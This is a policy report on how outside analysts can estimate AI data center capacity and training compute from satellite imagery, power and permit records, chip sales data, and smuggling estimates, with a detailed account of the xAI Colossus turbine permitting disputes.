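The time of day also affects how useful an image is. The World Meteorological Organization's register entry *Satellite* (2026) lists HotSat-2 as crossing the equator around local noon, which means it also crosses around midnight on the other half of each orbit. The midnight images should be easier to interpret, because the sun warms roofs during the day. SatVu plans a fleet of eight satellites, and Payload reports that the company eventually hopes to offer 20 passes a day. Until then, outsiders will get only occasional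 readings.

Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. They can follow construction in places where ordinary cameras rarely get a clear view, but they don't measure heat. The Federation of American Scientists leaves both radar and thermal imaging of data centers to future research, so there is little independent evidence about either.

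SatVu claims, in publicity reproduced in ADS's *SatVu releases first light imagery from HotSat-2*, that only thermal data can definitively show whether a facility is operating and how much of its capacity is in use. The published evidence better supports the more modest claim that its chief executive, Anthony Baker, made to Payload (2026), that thermal images complement other data and analysts often combine the two.

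### Training and serving users

Chips turn electricity into heat both when they train a model by adjusting its values and when they run a finished model to produce answers, which is called *inference*. The same cooling plant removes the heat in both cases, so a thermal image can't distinguish training from inference.

A detailed record of a site's power use might give some clues to what it is used for, though an outsider with only satellite images would not have one. Chips in a large training run work in step, while demand from users rises and falls over the day. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that it would be difficult to classify chip activity from power use if a well-resourced state were trying to deceive the observer, for example by running extra work to smooth out the pattern. They think the method has a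 better chance if inspectors, unlike outside observers, get temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labeled examples to learn from.

Training also includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model generates many answers, and software adjusts the model according to how good they are. Generating those answers takes the same kind of computation as replying to customers.

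Developers move chips between these jobs. Anthropic's S-1 filing, made public in October 2026, describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The company doesn't disclose how it decides the split, but its accounts give a rough idea of it. The table compares the split suggested by the accounts with two estimates for 2025, one from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and one that Epoch AI (2026) drew from press reports of Anthropic's finances.

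| Developer and period | Training, research and internal use | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | about 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 34% |

Final training runs account for only a small part of the middle column. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the final runs' share of research and development computing costs at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai. The latter two are Chinese developers that published their accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

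If OpenAI's share was still about a tenth in 2025, its final training runs used about 5 percent of all its computing. Someone who saw an OpenAI site running at a random moment and concluded that a frontier training run was under way would usually be wrong. That conclusion is more likely to be right at the largest sites, which companies build partly for large runs.

### Who is using the chips?

A site's owner is often public, but its use is less so. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site sometimes doesn't show who uses it or how much they use, because rental terms are often secret.

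SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic and Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, as users alongside SpaceXAI. Epoch AI learned this from company announcements. No physical sign outside the building would have shown that Anthropic was due to start using the site in June 2026.

Uncertainty about what chips are used for has a large effect on estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100e in December 2025, so the high estimate is about 2.5 times the low one. Google divides its many chips among DeepMind, outside cloud customers and its other products in proportions it doesn't publish. For SpaceXAI, the range is 551,000 to 700,000 H100e, and the high estimate is less than 1.3 times the low one.

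Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may not control the chips that run its models for these customers, and so may be unable to switch them to research.

Many large sites don't serve a frontier developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half.

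### From a site's capacity to a training run

The most that a site could have done in a given time is easy to calculate:

Training operations = H100e × 1.979 × 10^15 per second × utilization × seconds

*Utilization* is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training calculations. Take a cluster of 100,000 H100e that runs at 35 percent utilization for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds:

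100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5.4 × 10^26 operations

That is slightly more than the run that produced Grok 4. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. The same cluster would pass that threshold in about 40 hours. The next table gives times for three cluster sizes. The largest is all of Colossus 2, as Epoch AI estimated it in August 2026.

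| Cluster (H100e) | 10^25 operations | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 days | 167 days | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 100,000 | 1.7 days | 17 days | 84 days | 167 days |
| 1,112,000 | 3.6 hours | 36 hours | 7.5 days | 15 days |

Utilization adds a large uncertainty to any error in the capacity estimate. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At 15 percent, the 90-day run would total only 2.3 × 10^26 operations. Reinforcement learning uses chips even less efficiently.

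The table also assumes that the owner gives the whole cluster to one run, which would leave a company with fewer chips for its customers. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10^27 operations would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025. He said this "would be pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI needed the chips for users and experiments. A government that wanted one model badly enough might accept having fewer chips for other uses.

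A limit on the size of sites can't replace a limit on training runs, because a smaller site can complete the same run by taking longer. A cap of 100,000 H100e per site would rule out the five largest sites in the United States today, but a site at the cap could still complete a run the size of Grok 4's every three months. To prevent a run of 10^26 operations within a year at 35 percent utilization, the cap would have to be about 4,600 H100e, which would close many sites that only serve users. Developers can also train across several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough computing available.

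A cap on site size would still slow the largest training runs, and outsiders could check it with the methods they already have. But checking a limit on the runs themselves would require evidence of what the chips did and for how long.

### Computing capacity and better models

Even a perfect measure of the computing used to train a model would not reliably indicate how capable the model is. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less computing to train, although OpenAI has published neither figure.

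The reason is a change in training methods. Developers previously used about 100 times as much computing for *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict text, as for the later stages, called *post-training*. New techniques for training models to reason made extra post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match the performance that once took $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments and time, and the company faced pressure from competitors.

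OpenAI's total computing capacity roughly quadrupled during 2025, from about 386,000 to 1.7 million H100e, but GPT-5 took less training computing than GPT-4.5. Anyone who used the growth in capacity to predict a larger training run would have been wrong. The growth did reflect the company's overall effort, since Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more computing than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to take more training computing than GPT-4.5, because companies would soon exhaust the easy gains from post-training.

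Developers with less computing can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users, which Epoch AI calls a huge handicap. But some stay close to the leaders on some tests, even though Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. One way to catch up is to train on a stronger model's answers, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to do this. A developer can do this from rented servers, and a limit on the size of its data centers would not prevent it.

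## What do power, building and pollution records reveal?

Utilities, regulators and local governments hold records of what a company intends to build, whereas satellite images show what it has already built. Some of these records date from before anyone clears the land, and some give the site's electrical capacity directly. Epoch AI considers permits one of the most reliable sources on future plans, but warns that plans change and that local governments differ in what they publish.

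| Record | Who files it | Usual timing | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnection request | Developer, with a utility | Before construction, often before a tenant signs | Peak power wanted, location, target date |
| Utility commission case | Utility, with state regulators | One to several years before full power | New power plants and lines, their cost |
| Power-purchase agreement | Buyer and power producer sign it, and either may announce it | Any time | Megawatts, duration, power plant |
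| Tax abatement agreement | Developer and local government | Before construction | Minimum investment, buildings, deadlines |
| Air permit | Site owner or operator, with an environmental regulator | Before installing generators or turbines | Number, model and size of the machines, emission limits |
| Building and water permits | Site owner or builder | Shortly before and during construction | Floor plans, cooling plant, water use |
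| Securities filing | Company selling shares or already listed | When raising money, then at regular intervals | Spending, leases, sometimes power and chip counts |

### Requests for grid power

A developer who wants a large grid connection usually applies to the local utility, and the grid operator studies whether the network can carry the load. By late July 2026 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the grid operator for most of the state, had requests for 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of that for data centers, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). The Texas grid's record demand, set on July 22, was 91 gigawatts. The data centers' share of the requests, about 427 gigawatts, was some 20 times the combined capacity of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks worldwide.

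Developers will never build much of the capacity they request power for. HPPR's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT and data center companies both say many of the more than 1,800 projects lack financing or a tenant. In these *speculative requests*, a developer hopes that having land and a place in the queue will attract a cloud company that needs power quickly. Developers also make *duplicate requests*, asking for power for one project in several places and building wherever a utility can connect it soonest. A one-gigawatt project with three requests adds three gigawatts to the total.

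Texas has tried to discourage both speculative and duplicate requests for power. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires users of 75 megawatts or more to control the site, make a financial commitment before ERCOT studies the project, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. They do not have to disclose requests in other states. To enter ERCOT's first group study, Batch Zero, most developers also had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by July 24, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $50 million for a one-gigawatt site, or less than 0.2 percent of the roughly $30 billion that Epoch AI estimates such a site costs. The deposit would deter a landowner with no backer, but would do little to deter a large company from requesting power in two places.

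On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking a connection and stopped further approvals until it was done, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*. HPPR reports that the audit covers 250 to 300 projects with about 200 gigawatts of demand. In September ERCOT sorted the requests, with results that National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* sets out:

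| ERCOT's group | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Base load (top tier, conditional) | 204 | 66.4 |
| Studied load (second tier) | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 |

The groups add up to 735 projects and 496.5 gigawatts, which matches neither of the August totals, so ERCOT probably counted differently. It put only 13 percent of the power in its top tier and excluded 61 percent. Some excluded projects may be real but have missed a deadline, and some in the top tier may not be for AI, because the queue also includes factories, crypto mines and ordinary cloud services.

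A queue total is therefore nearly useless as an estimate of future AI capacity. Even ERCOT, which has the applications, could not turn them into a demand forecast, according to HPPR. The pause on grid connections could also affect the next long-term forecast, according to Walton (2026), *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*. As of November 28, ERCOT had published no notice ending the pause, and its audit reports were due on December 10.

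A single power request is more useful when an analyst can match it to a place. If a developer has asked for 800 megawatts beside a field where bulldozers have started work, the request gives a rough upper limit on the size of the facility being built there.

### Contracts for electricity

A signed contract for power is better evidence than a request, because the customer has agreed to pay. In November 2026, staff at the Texas utility commission proposed a standard contract for large users. It would set a minimum monthly bill based on the peak demand the customer reserves, so overstating that demand would cost money.

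When a customer needs more power than a utility has, the utility usually asks a state commission for permission to build, and the case file becomes public, often with parts redacted. In late 2024 Entergy Louisiana applied to build three gas-fired power plants totaling 2,262 megawatts, mainly to serve Meta's Hyperion site in Richland Parish. The commission approved them in August 2025. The plants' capacity is a good sign of the site's scale but doesn't measure its load, because a utility keeps some capacity in reserve and also serves other customers.

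The TVA, a federal power company, supplies local utilities in the Tennessee Valley. On November 7, 2024, its board approved 150 megawatts for xAI's first Memphis site, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned compilation that quotes permits and court papers. xAI had already been running chips there for months.

A *power-purchase agreement* is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a particular plant. In September 2024 the power company Constellation announced that it would restart an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, and sell the output to Microsoft under a 20-year agreement. Microsoft wanted the electricity to match what its data centers across a multistate grid consume, so an outsider can't tell from the agreement where those data centers are or which of them run AI chips. A company can also sign one agreement for several sites, or several agreements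 for one site.

### Permits, tax deals and company filings

Air permits are often the most informative records because they cover backup diesel generators, which pollute when they run. The permits list the number and capacity of the generators, and operators often install enough to power the whole site at peak load. But Epoch AI cautions that some install much less, and that this is increasingly common at the largest AI sites, so an estimate based on generator capacity can be far too low. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name.

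An analyst has to know which office handles a site's air permits. In Memphis, the Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation leaves them to Shelby County's own program. The department also exempts sources that emit less than 5 tons a year of any regulated pollutant, so a small site with few generators may have no permit.

Politics can also interrupt permitting. On September 21, 2026, Abbott told the Texas environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers, and it was issuing them again by November 16. Someone counting new Texas permits in October would have seen an apparent collapse in construction that had nothing to do with demand.

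Building and water permits describe equipment that analysts can check in satellite images, such as the cooling towers at Google's Omaha site. A permit may cover less than its title suggests. The Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025) describes a permit for the Colossus Water Recycling Plant in Memphis. The permit covers the treatment and reuse of wastewater, and analysts can't work out from it how much power the computers draw.

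In a tax abatement agreement, a local government lowers a developer's property taxes in return for investment. Epoch AI used one to study Goodnight, a data center that the developer Crusoe is building in Texas. Developers can lose the tax break if they invest less than they promised, so they have reason to promise less than they plan to spend. The agreed investment is therefore often a lower bound on the planned investment.

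Securities filings come much later, but companies face legal penalties for false statements in them. The S-1 filing that covers Colossus 2 gives a processor count and a power figure, which are far more precise than anything visible from above, but the chips were already at the site when it was filed. Companies that don't sell shares to the public don't have to file.

### Hidden owners and private power

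Developers often buy land and apply for permits through a *shell company*, a firm with no business of its own that a parent company sets up for the purpose. This keeps sellers from raising their prices, but it also means that a simple search for the parent's name won't find the records. For example, the applicant for the Memphis water permit is CTC Property LLC. The public notice from the Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation (2025) mentions xAI only as a landmark in the address, which places the plant "between xAI and" a sewage works.

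Analysts identify the company behind a shell company by comparing records. *xAI Colossus Memphis* links CTC Property to xAI through a shared mailing address in Lakeway, Texas. Land records also help. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists county ownership maps, Virginia's generator inventories and Irish planning files among the sources for one public tracker.

Developers also ask utilities and local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, which may forbid them to name the company or reveal how much power it wants. The documents usually become public when a hearing or permit requires them, but by then the company may have spent months preparing the site. In Memphis, council members said at several meetings that they had learned of xAI's plans from the press.

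A site that generates all its own electricity behind the meter files no interconnection request. According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), such a site may also fall outside Abbott's audit, as may sites in the roughly 50 Texas counties that ERCOT doesn't serve. Gas turbines leave other evidence, though, because they burn fuel from a pipeline, stand outdoors and normally need an air permit. At xAI's sites in and around Memphis, regulators didn't require that permit until long after the turbines were running.

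### The turbines at Colossus

xAI started its first Memphis site, Colossus, in the summer of 2024, before it had enough grid power, and used gas turbines to make up the difference. The appeal that opponents later filed, as *xAI Colossus Memphis* summarizes it, puts 16 turbines with about 106 megawatts in a satellite image from June 12. None had an air permit. In August the Shelby County Health Department said that the turbines were temporary and didn't need one, as the Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024) reported.

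The Southern Environmental Law Center challenged the department on August 26 in its *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024). Its lawyers had tried several times to get documents about the turbines and had received nothing relevant. They cited a press report that the turbines produced 2.5 megawatts each, a figure apparently drawn from satellite images posted on X. The later appeal identifies 14 of the turbines as 5.2-megawatt machines, so the press report had the right number of small turbines but less than half their power.

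That winter xAI applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines. It had already been running turbines for about six months, according to *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025).

On April 9, 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center and its allies sent the county aerial photographs of xAI's data center. The photographs showed 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 megawatts, almost the same as a public gas plant in nearby Brownsville, according to the center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*. In mid-April the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, claimed that only 15 were in use. The blog 512 Pixels noted that xAI's application listed the same number. Thermal images from that month showed 33 turbines giving off heat, which contradicts the mayor's claim.

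The health department replied that the temporary turbines were irrelevant to its review of the 15 permanent ones, the Memphis Flyer reported. Its director, Michelle Taylor, said an air permit means only that an application "meets the legal requirement to pollute the environment" (Dries, *Officials seeks public comment on xAI air permit*). xAI cited the department's finding that the company's project would not raise pollution above national limits. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, called the 15 turbines a "secondary emergency backup power source".

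The department issued permit 01156-01PC on July 2, 2025. It covers 15 Solar SMT-130 turbines with potential emissions of 87.14 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The turbines must have equipment that removes much of that pollution, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. The newspaper names xAI Operations LLC as the permit holder, while *xAI Colossus Memphis*, which quotes the permit file, names CTC Property. The permit expires on January 2, 2027 (Belanger, 2025, *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*).

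A satellite image from the day before the department issued the permit shows at least 24 turbines still on the site, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). When the permit was issued, at least 11 turbines on the site were not covered by it. In a separate letter, the department explained that it classed temporary turbines of any size as "nonroad engines", which don't need its permits.

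No turbine was permitted before July 2025, and the department granted a permit for 15 turbines as new construction while others were still standing beside them. Some later accounts get this sequence wrong, including IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* (2026), which reports that xAI removed 20 of its 35 turbines and then obtained permits for the remaining 15.

The NAACP (2025), an American civil rights organization, and a local group appealed to the county's air pollution board. According to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, the board dismissed the appeal by six votes to one on December 15, 2025, because xAI said it had removed the unpermitted turbines. The board therefore never decided whether the turbines had needed permits. On January 15, 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule that such turbines need air permits even when they are portable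 or temporary. The rule applies to the whole industry, although the headline of IBTimes UK's *xAI's Colossus 2 AI Goes Gigawatt‑Scale* (2026) presents it as a finding against xAI.

Colossus also shows how far apart the records can be on a site's power. Its published capacity is 300 megawatts.

| Evidence on Colossus | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Grid power that the TVA board approved, November 2024 | 150 |
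| 15 permitted turbines, at about 16.5 megawatts each | about 248 |
| 35 photographed turbines, April 2025 | 422 |

An estimate based only on the grid approval would have been half the site's published capacity, and one based on turbines counted in the photographs would have been 1.4 times that capacity. The first leaves out the turbines, and the second assumes every turbine ran at full power with none in reserve. Adding grid power to turbine capacity isn't reliable either, because xAI may have used one to back up the other.

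### The second plant, in Mississippi

xAI did much the same for Colossus 2, on a larger scale. The earliest sign came in May 2025, when the law center obtained a plan by xAI's consultants for modeling air pollution from turbines at the second Memphis site. The records did not include a permit application, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025). *xAI Colossus Memphis* gives the planned number as 40 to 90. xAI then put the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from the data center and under a different state's regulator. An analyst who kept watching Shelby County's permit files would have missed them.

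In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental department wrote that it understood the turbines to be "mobile" and "temporary" because they would stay on trailers. Under that reading, they could run for up to 12 months without a permit. The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), the main allegation is that at least 27 turbines, totaling at least 495 megawatts, were installed between August and December 2025.

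Regulators' emails showed that xAI had 59 unpermitted gas turbines in July 2026, twice as many as it had admitted (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). By October, the NAACP's lawsuit against the company covered 69 turbines (Mississippi Today, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*).

Mississippi's permit board had approved 41 permanent turbines for MZX Tech in March 2026. The NAACP (2026) and its allies appealed, and the board upheld the permit after a hearing on November 9 and 10, as Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*. The permit covers turbines the company may install, while the other figures count turbines running without a permit. The permit therefore did not show how many turbines, or which ones, were running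 at the plant in July.

In August, the company said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a permitted plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). The permanent turbines were late, so Mississippi let some of the temporary ones run for five more months.

On October 30 the federal judge, Debra Brown, refused to dismiss the lawsuit and held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules. She had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request to stop the turbines while the case continued. Earlier that month she had rejected an attempt to end the case by the Justice Department, which had called the data center "a matter of paramount national security". A government that sees a cluster this way has a reason to exempt it from the procedures that create public records.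 At Southaven, the state's reading of the word "temporary" had already exempted the cluster from those procedures for a year.

### Reporting that the law requires

Most of these records exist because a company wanted something from a government or a utility, but the European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires annual reports from owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. A 2024 regulation lists what they must send to a European database, including installed IT power, floor area, and energy and water use.

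The 500-kilowatt threshold is low for AI. By Epoch AI's formula, that much power supports about 240 chips rated at 1,200 watts, or about 600 H100 equivalents if each chip performs 5.0 quadrillion operations a second. Annual energy use, which neither satellite images nor permits provide, would show whether a large site had been mostly idle. But the regulation keeps individual sites' figures confidential, so the public sees totals by country.

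Reports also depend on enforcement. Texas requires data centers to answer a survey of their water and power use, and Abbott cited some centers' failure to comply as a reason for his August audit. The EU directive exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection, so a military cluster in Europe would not appear in the database.

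## What do chip sales and shipment data add?

Only a few companies supply AI chips, so analysts can use sales and shipment data to estimate how many exist, including those in data centers with no public filings. They can then compare that total with the number they can place at known sites. The data give a fairly good estimate of world production but a much weaker one of where the chips are.

### Why AI chips can be counted

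Six companies design most of the world's AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer. Epoch AI thinks all other designers combined, including Meta, Microsoft and Intel, probably account for less than 10 percent of world AI computing capacity.

Most of these designers don't own factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the processors for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. An AI chip also needs *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. TSMC then joins the processor and the memory on a shared base, a step called *advanced packaging*.

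A shortage of packaging or memory limits how many finished chips companies can sell, so analysts who know the supply of either can estimate the maximum output. For example, an H200 carries 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and an H100 carries 80, so the same memory supply is enough for a little over half as many H200s as H100s.

In February 2025 Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that Amazon would get about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. A year later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million in all. Epoch AI estimates that about 300,000 of those dated from 2024, which leaves 1.1 million for 2025. The match is probably partly luck, because packaging happens some time before delivery and the 2024 figure is an estimate.

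### From revenue to a number of chips

Chip designers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, but companies listed on a stock exchange have to publish their revenue. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the quarterly revenue, splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each part by an average price. The H100 and H200 belong to a generation that Nvidia calls Hopper, which brought in about 80 percent of its AI computing revenue in 2023 and 2024. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, that revenue was $102.3 billion. With Epoch AI's average Hopper price for 2024, about $28,200, the sum is:

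$102.3 billion × 0.80 ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.9 million chips

Epoch AI's full model works quarter by quarter and estimates about 2.7 million chips for 2024. The price is the main uncertainty because discounts are private. With Epoch AI's price range of $25,000 to $32,000 per chip, the simple calculation gives 2.6 to 3.3 million.

Nvidia later released figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's model. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China through October, and a slide gave 6 million for the next generation, Blackwell. The slide counted each Blackwell chip's two pieces of silicon separately, so the usual count is 3 million. Epoch AI's model had estimated 4.3 million Hopper GPUs, about 8 percent too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs, about 15 percent too low.

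Google doesn't report how many TPUs it gets, but it buys them through Broadcom, an American chip company that reports its AI revenue. Epoch AI estimates that about $12 billion of Broadcom's 2025 revenue came from Google's chips. It then estimates the price of each chip from the cost of its silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and from Broadcom's gross margin, which it puts at around 60 percent:

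Price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A seventh-generation TPU that costs Broadcom $5,000 to make would sell for about $12,500 at a 60% gross margin. Epoch AI's middle estimate is $12,000, and outside analysts have given prices from $8,000 to $13,000. The same spending would buy 50% more chips at $8,000 than at $12,000.

Epoch AI had the most trouble estimating Amazon's chips. In January 2026 it published an estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It had estimated, partly from satellite images, that about a million were running at New Carlisle and a second site in Mississippi, and then scaled up to allow for chips elsewhere. On February 5 Amazon put the total at 1.4 million. The difference of 1.1 million chips equals roughly 730,000 H100e. The estimate for the two sites may well have been about right, but Epoch AI overestimated the number of chips elsewhere.

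The table gives some of Epoch AI's estimates. Those for Nvidia cover 2022 through October 2025 and leave out the weaker versions of its chips made for China. The others cover 2024 and 2025.

| Chip | Estimated number | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 4.3 million | Revenue and prices |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | 2.54 million | Revenue and prices |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.4 million | Company statement |
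| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.25 million | Outside analysts |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 135,000 | Annual reports |

The six designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than half of it that year. For most of the estimates for individual chips in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of the 90 percent interval is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have failed or been retired, but it expects that to matter little while sales grow this fast.

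### Who bought them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign to an owner. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI relies on the company's statements that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, and on analysts' estimates of how that half divides among them. It then compares the result with each customer's total capital spending. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. Keeping that share for 2025 would have meant that Nvidia received a shrinking part of Meta's fast-growing budget. Epoch AI considered this unlikely and raised the share to about 13 percent.

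CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, offers a better test because it publishes more. It disclosed 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. For 2025 it disclosed only megawatts, so Epoch AI used those to estimate the number and type of new GPUs. At typical rental prices, that fleet would have generated about $4.9 billion in revenue in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

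Roughly a quarter of Nvidia computing capacity belongs to owners that Epoch AI doesn't list separately, including dozens of smaller cloud companies and many government-backed projects outside the United States. Nvidia often sells to a server maker that sells to the final owner, so its records may not show where a chip ended up. Most of the smuggled chips that investigators know of passed through this part of the market, via server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies.

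### Comparing chips sold with chips located

With a world total in hand, analysts can subtract the chips they have placed at known sites. The remainder is the capacity that nobody has publicly placed:

Unplaced capacity = capacity sold and installed − capacity located

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its site database had 46 percent coverage, up from about 15 percent at its launch in November 2025. That leaves 54 percent unplaced, with a range of 21 to 70 percent based on the 90 percent interval for coverage (30 to 79 percent). Most of the improvement probably came from searching harder, since Epoch AI has been adding sites outside the United States and using more satellite images.

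Much of the remainder is in the smaller and older sites that Epoch AI leaves out, but a small fraction of it would be enough for a frontier training run. One percent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is 200,000 H100e, and a cluster of that size running at 35 percent of its peak speed could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in about six weeks. Even a database with 99 percent coverage could therefore miss a frontier training cluster, and Epoch AI's interval for coverage is 49 percentage points wide.

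Sales totals also overstate how many chips are running, because there is a delay between sale and use. Epoch AI usually assumes a delay of three months, which gives an estimate of 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 out of 20 million sold. Most of the other 4 million are waiting for buildings, but an outsider with only the totals can't tell delayed chips from diverted ones.

The two sides of the subtraction aren't fully independent either, because Epoch AI uses its ownership estimates to infer the chips at many sites.

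The same subtraction is far more informative for a single company whose purchases are known and whose sites have been inspected. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia inspected its data centers, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. That leaves about 50,000 GPUs, or 37 percent of the imports, unaccounted for.

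Some of the missing chips might have been waiting for installation. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that American officials found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal inquiry. Explaining the gap has taken investigators more than two years, even with a known buyer, a list of purchases and people inside the buildings.

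### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Chip smuggling is the best available test of shipment data because it is the clearest known case of people deliberately hiding large numbers of AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips reached China in breach of those rules through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3 percent of all AI computing capacity sold worldwide and roughly a third of China's.

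Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first begins with *diversion*, the point at which chips leave the legal supply chain. Epoch AI listed every case it could find in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undiscovered cases.

Two cases account for 89 percent of the list's total, and neither is certain. The Justice Department has accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent it on to China. Epoch AI converts that to 141,000 H100e, but the indictment states explicitly that $510 million of servers reached China, about a fifth of the sum. The other case is Megaspeed's missing chips, which add 111,000 H100e. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. A plea deal in a case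 against a company called Hao Global supports the claim that its chips reached China, but that case involved only 1,776 H100s.

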